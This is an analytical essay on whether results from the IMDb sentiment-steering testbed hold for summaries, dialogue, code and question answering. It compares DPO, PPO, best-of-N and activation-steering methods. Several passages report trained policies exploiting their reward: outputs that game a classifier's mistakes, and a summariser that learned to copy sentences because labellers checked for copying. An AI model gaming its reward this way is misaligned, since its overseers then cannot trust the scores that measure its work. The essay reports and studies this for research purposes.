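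When a method optimises the classifier directly, the grade measures how well the method maximises that classifier's score. Ahmed and colleagues say their classifier can be interpreted as the ground truth because it steers the text. This is reasonable for a test of steering, but it makes the result true by definition, and a text that exploits the classifier's mistakes counts as a success. They also report a perplexity of 21.0 for their steered reviews and 21.2 for unselected ones. This is evidence that the steered reviews aren't gibberish, but it can't confirm that they are positive.

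When a reward model is trained on the classifier's labels, the experimenter can see where the two disagree, which is what a study of over-optimisation needs. This comparison does not reveal the classifier's own mistakes. If the classifier scores text about romantic films too highly, its labels will favour that text in the training pairs, the reward model will learn to favour it too, and the classifier will give the resulting samples high scores.

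A separate judge can expose some of these mistakes. Suppose every continuation of a prompt is negative and the selecting classifier wrongly accepts 5 per cent of them. Best-of-50 then returns an accepted text 92 per cent of the time, but the true success rate is zero.

| Judge | Reported success rate |
|---|---|
| The selecting classifier itself | 92% |
| A separate judge that shares half of its mistakes | 46% |
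| A separate judge with equally frequent but independent mistakes | 5% |

A second classifier is more useful the more its mistakes differ from the first's, and two networks trained on the same reviews are likely to share many mistakes. Deng and Raffel's reward model and judge were both trained on SST-2. Their designs differ, but both could have learned a shortcut that works on SST-2.

The comparison also favours two of the rival methods, PPO and a fine-tuning method called Quark, because they were trained using the same sentiment classifier that judged the results. Reward-augmented decoding did about as well without that advantage, so it might have come out ahead with an independent judge.

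An external judge's scores can also change over time. Deng and Raffel graded the texts in their toxic language experiments with Perspective API, an online scoring service, and had to rescore the outputs of every earlier method for this reason. A classifier with fixed, downloadable weights avoids this problem.

A second classifier cannot reveal mistakes it shares with the first, so someone has to read the outputs, preferably the highest-scoring ones, because optimisation concentrates any errors there. If readers check 100 randomly chosen texts from the top-scoring group and find them all positive, the experimenter can be 95 per cent confident that the classifier misjudges fewer than about 3 per cent of that group. This check does not show whether people would also prefer those texts.

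## Which findings carry over to open-ended writing?

A sentiment classifier's scores don't always match people's judgements of which text is more positive. Ziegler and colleagues trained one policy on the scores of their Amazon-review classifier and another on 5,000 comparisons by human labellers, who were asked to reward "positive and happy" continuations of a story. Labellers preferred the policy trained on human comparisons in 77 per cent of contexts.

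The classifier had learned from product reviews, so the switch to stories may explain part of the gap. The judges also came from the same labelling company as the people who supplied the training comparisons. Ziegler and colleagues warn that such a test can favour a policy that has learned its labellers' habits. The result shows that the classifier was a poor substitute for these labellers, but it is weaker evidence about readers in general.

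Findings about methods might still hold under a different reward. The most direct way to check is to run the same method on a sentiment task and a harder one, as a few studies have done.

### How many human labels a task needs

The sentiment policy needed few human labels. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 comparisons worked about equally well, and results got worse only below 5,000. A second style task, in which labellers rewarded "vividly descriptive" text, gave nearly the same results. For summaries of Reddit posts and news articles, the researchers used up to 60,000 labels. The table gives the percentage of texts on which at least two of three labellers preferred the first policy named.

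| Comparison | Sentiment | Reddit summaries | News summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy against the untrained model | 88% | 96% | 91% |
| More labels against fewer | 52% (20,000 against 5,000) | 40% (60,000 against 30,000) | 62% (60,000 against 30,000) |
| Labels collected during training against labels collected beforehand | 50% | 64% | 65% |

The paper's introduction gives 86 per cent where its results table has 88, and 71 per cent where the table has 64. The table is the better source because it lists every comparison.

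Collecting labels during training made a difference only for summaries. It lets the reward model learn from the texts the policy currently writes, which may be quite unlike the reference model's. But on Reddit posts, the policy with 60,000 labels lost to the one with 30,000. Unless the extra labels did harm, chance differences between training runs can shift a result by about ten points, which makes the 64 and 65 per cent less convincing. Overlap in wording with human-written summaries, a second measure, rose by about 3 points on news articles and hardly at all on Reddit posts.

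The policy trained on summarisation labels also learned, unexpectedly, to copy whole sentences, which it did 71 per cent of the time on Reddit posts and 98 per cent on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones for 96 per cent of posts and 84 per cent of articles, but they liked the first three sentences of the text even better. Copying kept the summaries mostly accurate. The researchers checked 30 from each dataset and found 26 accurate for Reddit and 29 for news, compared with 8 and 19 from a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries. But they suspect that some labellers simply checked for copying, because it is a quick way to tell that a summary is accurate.

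Fitting a reward model to human choices and training against it worked on both kinds of task. The 5,000-label figure applied only to style, as did the finding that labels collected beforehand are good enough.

### DPO and PPO change places

On IMDb, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO achieved higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO was trained on the true reward. They also compared the two methods on summarising Reddit posts, with human preference pairs as training data. Summaries have no true reward, so GPT-4 compared each one with a human-written summary. DPO's summaries won 61 per cent of the time against the human-written ones, and PPO's won 57 per cent.

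People who compared the two policies' summaries directly chose DPO's 58 per cent of the time. With 272 responses, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 52 to 64 per cent if the responses are independent. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54 per cent of the time when it was asked to favour conciseness and 47 per cent when it wasn't. DPO's lead was therefore small enough that changing the judge's prompt could reverse it.

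For dialogue, Rafailov and colleagues used best-of-128 as a rough stand-in for PPO because they had no good PPO policy. They tried a publicly available one but found no setting in which it did better than an ordinary language model.

Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained dialogue models with DPO and with more carefully tuned PPO. In GPT-4's comparisons, PPO's answers won 42 per cent of the time and DPO's 30 per cent, with 28 per cent ties.

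Their programming experiments resemble IMDb more closely, because a program can easily get a nearly perfect reward by running test cases. APPS and CodeContests are collections of programming problems. The APPS figures give the share of introductory problems solved by at least one of five programs. For CodeContests, the model writes 1,000 programs per problem, and ten are selected for submission using public tests.

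| Model and test | Fine-tuning only | DPO | DPO with newly sampled pairs | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, APPS | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| 13 billion, APPS | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| 34 billion, APPS | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| 34 billion, CodeContests | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

After one pass of training on the CodeContests pairs, the DPO model produced many meaningless code fragments and solved none of the problems. PPO did well on the larger models, but at 7 billion parameters it was no better than fine-tuning alone.

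PPO's success also depended on its settings. With batches of 64 outputs, the 34-billion-parameter model solved only 18.0 per cent of the introductory APPS problems, less than half as many as before PPO training. Rescaling the training signal within each batch raised this to 38.1 per cent, larger batches to 42.3 per cent, and letting the reference model slowly follow the policy to 44.4 per cent. On dialogue, the same three changes together raised the average reward only from 0.706 to 0.718, so tuning PPO on dialogue alone would have suggested that these settings hardly matter.

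*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on a 13-billion-parameter chat model with five preference datasets, using the same preference pairs for both methods. Averaged over 11 benchmarks, PPO scored higher than DPO with every dataset, but only by 0.1 to 1.2 points.

| Skill | PPO's average lead over DPO, in points |
|---|---|
| Coding | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2.3 |
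| Reasoning | 1.3 |
| Instruction following | 0.1 |
| Factual knowledge | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO's safety lead comes almost entirely from one dataset, on which it was 12 points ahead. On the other four, PPO and DPO were within a point of each other. The preference data also mattered far more than the algorithm. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0.

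More recent comparisons suggest that the ranking can depend on model size. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) combines several measures of a model's written reasoning, including how well the reasoning supports a reference explanation.

| Model size | GRPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 0.250 | 0.315 |
| 3 billion | 0.055 | 0.165 |
| 7 billion | 0.720 | 0.435 |

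Both methods did worse at 3 billion parameters than at 1.5 billion. The study attributes this to using the same training settings at every size. Unsuitable settings could also have affected the ranking of the small models.

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) found that DPO was less accurate than plain fine-tuning at 3 billion parameters (16.0 against 18.0 per cent) but more accurate at 7 billion (83.9 against 76.4 per cent). The gap at the smaller size is about as large as DPO's variation between random seeds, but the gap at the larger size is harder to attribute to that variation. The task also matters, since in tests with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the advantage of reinforcement learning on newly sampled outputs disappeared on competition-level mathematics. The study concludes that the choice of algorithm matters most when accuracy depends on giving the answer in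 the right format.

The ranking of DPO and PPO from DPO's IMDb experiment held weakly on summaries and reversed on dialogue and code. Both reversals appeared in models with 7 billion parameters, while the IMDb experiment used GPT-2-large, which has only 774 million.

### A loss that failed on summaries

Rafailov and colleagues included unlikelihood training in their IMDb comparison but left it out of their summarisation and dialogue experiments because it produced mostly meaningless responses there. One summary of a Reddit post began with "girl" and then repeated "when" dozens of times.

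For a preferred text w and a rejected text l, unlikelihood training minimises

−ln π(w) + α ln π(l), where α sets the strength of the second term.

The second term has no lower limit, because ln π(l) keeps falling as the probability of l approaches zero. Training can therefore keep lowering the probability of a text that the policy would already never write in practice. DPO multiplies each adjustment by sigmoid(r̂(l) − r̂(w)), where r̂ is the reward implied by the policy. This factor is 0.5 when the two texts have equal implied rewards and 0.007 when the preferred text's implied reward is higher by 5, so DPO almost stops adjusting a pair that it has learned.

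Rafailov and colleagues attribute the meaningless text to the unlimited second term, but that term was also present on IMDb. The difference may arise because two summaries of the same post share names and facts, so lowering the probability of the bad summary also suppresses words that a good one needs. The experiments described here did not test this explanation. Unlikelihood's place on the IMDb frontier also doesn't show that its reviews were readable, because the frontier measures only sentiment and divergence.

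### Selection transfers more reliably

The formulas for the rank and KL divergence of a best-of-N winner hold for any reward without ties, so they apply to summaries as well as film reviews. The empirical results are also fairly consistent. Best-of-N had the best trade-off between average reward and divergence in Amini and colleagues' sentiment experiment, and it stayed close to the theoretical limit when Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested it on summarisation and safety.

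Those comparisons used the same reward to select samples and to grade them. When Rafailov and colleagues selected summaries and dialogue answers with a learned reward model and had GPT-4 judge the selected texts, performance levelled off after roughly 64 to 128 samples. Gao and colleagues' work on general instructions also showed diminishing or negative returns, so the general pattern extends beyond sentiment, but the best number of samples still has to be found for each task.

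In open-ended writing too, a reward model that is good for selecting among samples may not be good for training. Ivison and colleagues used four reward models for both best-of-N selection and PPO training. RewardBench, in the table below, is a public test of how well a reward model judges pairs of answers.

| Reward model | RewardBench score | Gain from best-of-N, in points | Benchmark average after PPO |
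|---|---|---|---|
| 13 billion parameters, trained on UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 62.2 |
| 13 billion, trained on mixed data | 79.8 | 7.3 | 61.6 |
| 70 billion, trained on UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 62.8 |
| 70 billion, trained on mixed data | 73.9 | 9.5 | 61.8 |

With UltraFeedback data, the larger reward model added 4.5 points to the gain from selection but only 0.6 points to the result of PPO. These figures aren't quite comparable, because the starting model averaged about 51 in the selection test and 56.8 in the training test. The difference is still large, and it fits Razin and colleagues' argument that ordering outputs correctly is enough for selection but not for efficient training. The reward model with the highest RewardBench score also wasn't the best selector, so a high score on a fixed set of pairs is an incomplete guide here, as it was in the small examples of over-optimisation.

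### The same methods on three tasks

*Direct Hidden-State Alignment* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, September 2026) follows several methods across tasks. The researchers leave a model's weights unchanged and alter the activity of a few attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between words. To find suitable heads, they switch off one at a time and measure how the score for the wanted behaviour changes.

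On Qwen2.5-14B, which has 14 billion parameters, this way of choosing heads won 56.1 per cent of comparisons with human-written Reddit summaries. The other ways, including three random choices, won between 48 and 50 per cent. It also did best on ConFiQA, a set of questions whose accompanying text contradicts what the model learned in training. The answer supported by the text appeared in 83.5 per cent of its outputs, compared with 75.2 per cent for the next-best method.

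On IMDb, the same method with the same model did worse than two rivals and one of the random choices. An experimenter who chose a method for Qwen2.5-14B using only the sentiment results would have rejected the one that worked best on both harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues got their main IMDb results with GPT-2-large, and they say they don't assume the ranking of methods found with that model holds unchanged for Qwen.

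They also compared their full method, CAST, with DPO and two other methods that alter a model's internal activity, BiPO and LoReFT. The table shows the version of CAST that acts throughout the text.

| Method | IMDb, GPT-2-large | Reddit summaries, GPT-J-6B: wins against human summaries | ConFiQA, Llama-3-8B: exact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Reference level | 62.1% | 44.0% |
| CAST | Reached DPO's reward with slightly less divergence | 61.7% | 0.0% |
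| BiPO | Didn't reach DPO's reward | 51.9% | 70.8% |
| LoReFT | Didn't reach DPO's reward | 47.1% | 52.1% |

BiPO and LoReFT trailed on IMDb and summaries but beat DPO on exact answers. CAST scored zero on exact answers partly because it added extra words, such as a person's occupation, which the metric does not allow. Its outputs included the right answer 82 per cent of the time.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Each task uses a different language model, so the table can't separate the effect of the task from that of the model. The DPO models were public releases, and their training data may differ from the data used for the other methods.

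Zhang and colleagues offer a clue to why sentiment might be unusual. They looked for inputs on which some parts of the model pushed towards the wanted behaviour and others pushed away from it by more than a set amount. They found this conflict in 289 of 300 Reddit posts and 283 of 300 ConFiQA questions, but in only 28 of 300 IMDb film reviews. These counts aren't directly comparable because the scores have different units and thresholds. But within the IMDb reviews, 52 attention heads had a clearly positive average effect on sentiment and none had a clearly negative one. Making GPT-2-large more positive may therefore mostly mean strengthening tendencies it already has.

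### Why a result may fail to transfer

In sentiment generation, good outputs are common from the start. If half of a model's reviews are positive, a batch of any reasonable size contains many examples to reinforce. Suppose instead that the model writes code and 1 program in 1,000 passes its tests. A batch of 64 has a 6 per cent chance of containing a success, while a batch of 1,024 has a 64 per cent chance. This would explain why larger batches helped so much on code, although Xu and colleagues didn't test the explanation directly.

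Preference pairs are also harder to build when the model rarely succeeds. Xu and colleagues sampled five programs for each APPS problem, and for many problems none was correct. In those cases, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the preferred program. That solution may be very different from anything the model would write, whereas the IMDb pairs in Rafailov and colleagues' experiment all came from the reference model.

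A small example from Xu and colleagues shows why the source of the pairs matters to DPO. The reference model writes outputs A and B half the time each and never writes C. The only preference pair ranks A above B. If a and b are the new policy's probabilities for A and B, the DPO loss is

ln(1 + (b/a)^β).

The loss is at its minimum whenever b = 0 and a is above zero. A policy that writes A 10 per cent of the time and C 90 per cent of the time therefore minimises the loss, although no comparison supports C. PPO with a KL penalty can't produce this policy, because giving C any positive probability would make the divergence infinite. If the reference model were a real language model, it would give C a small positive probability, so the penalty would be finite but large.

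They then found a related problem in SafeRLHF, a dataset about helpful and safe answers. A model trained with DPO gave safe answers only 55.4 per cent of the time when the starting model had been fine-tuned on unrelated instructions. Fine-tuning the starting model on the dataset's safe answers first raised the rate to 71.8 per cent. Using the fine-tuned model's own answers for several rounds of DPO instead raised it to 99.9 per cent, although the answers were still less helpful than those from PPO. The IMDb testbed avoids most of this problem because its pairs come from the model being trained.

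Good open-ended writing also needs several qualities, which can conflict. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO to train a model on 2023 preference data from Chatbot Arena, where volunteers vote between chatbots' answers, its instruction-following score rose from 44.2 to 50.8, but its safety score fell from 91.8 to 67.3. A single positive-sentiment reward can't reveal such a trade-off. Labels that rate each quality separately seem to help. On UltraFeedback, using the average of the separate ratings gave a mean benchmark score of 61.0, compared with 60.3 for one overall rating.

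Readers can often recognise sentiment from a few words, but they have to compare a summary with its source to judge its accuracy. Ziegler and colleagues suggest that style needed few labels because language models can already learn to recognise sentiment from a handful of examples. The copying policy shows what can happen when labellers use a shortcut to judge a quality that takes effort to check.

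Simulated judges are consistent, whereas people often disagree with one another. This difference depends more on whether the labels are simulated or human than on whether the task is sentiment or summarisation. In Ziegler and colleagues' experiments, the researchers agreed with one another about as often on Reddit summaries as on sentiment, and they agreed with the hired labellers more often on summaries (46 per cent of the time against 38). Disagreement probably makes close comparisons harder to settle. In Rafailov and colleagues' study, two people gave the same verdict on DPO against PPO 65 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent when one set of summaries was clearly worse. Wrong labels may also matter more on harder tasks, since the corrected version of DPO recovered completely on IMDb but lost several points on chat data.

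Short outputs are a less certain cause. Errors can build up over a long text, and a single score is a vaguer signal for 500 words than for 24 tokens. But no study here varies length while holding the task fixed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, short reviews can't explain the differences, because the reviews averaged more than 200 tokens and the summaries had a maximum of 100.

Small, old models may also be a cause. The reversals between 3 and 7 billion parameters support this, though both concern reasoning and accuracy on problems with known answers. For writing, the best evidence is that Zhang and colleagues' way of choosing heads did less well on IMDb when they moved to Qwen2.5-14B. That move changed both the model family and the size, so we can't tell which was responsible.

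### When isolation is a good defence

Defenders of the testbed can reply that it is meant to be simple. Rafailov and colleagues used IMDb for what they call a "controlled evaluation", because they could measure the frontier only with a known reward. They then used GPT-4 and human judges for summaries and dialogue. On this view, the testbed isolates one part of the process, and the greater complexity of other tasks is not a criticism of it.

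A small sentiment task is enough when the claim is about the part it isolates. An experimenter who knows the reward can show that a PPO run stopped short of the best possible policy, or that selecting among samples can favour a reward model's mistakes. One clear case shows that such a failure is possible. Derivations that assume nothing about the content of the text also don't need a second task, provided their other conditions hold.

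Quantities, such as the number of labels a task needs or the best value of N, carry over less well because they depend on features that the testbed removes. Rankings of methods also carry over less well. For example, DPO's lead on IMDb over PPO with the true reward could come from the algorithms or from the settings of those runs. The programming experiments, where PPO also had a nearly perfect reward, show how much the settings can matter.

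Xu and colleagues show how to test whether a mechanism found in a simple example also applies to a harder task. They began with the three-output example, then built a simulation with eight prompts and eight possible responses. In the simulation, DPO raised the probability of some responses that no preference pair covered, in one case from 0.11 to 0.23. They therefore predicted that DPO would work better on real language models when its preference pairs resemble the policy's own outputs. The SafeRLHF experiment confirmed this for safety but not for helpfulness.

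Using the testbed to screen methods saves compute but is riskier, because a method that fails on film reviews may still work on a harder task. BiPO and LoReFT would both have failed such a screening on IMDb, yet both gave more exact answers than DPO on ConFiQA.
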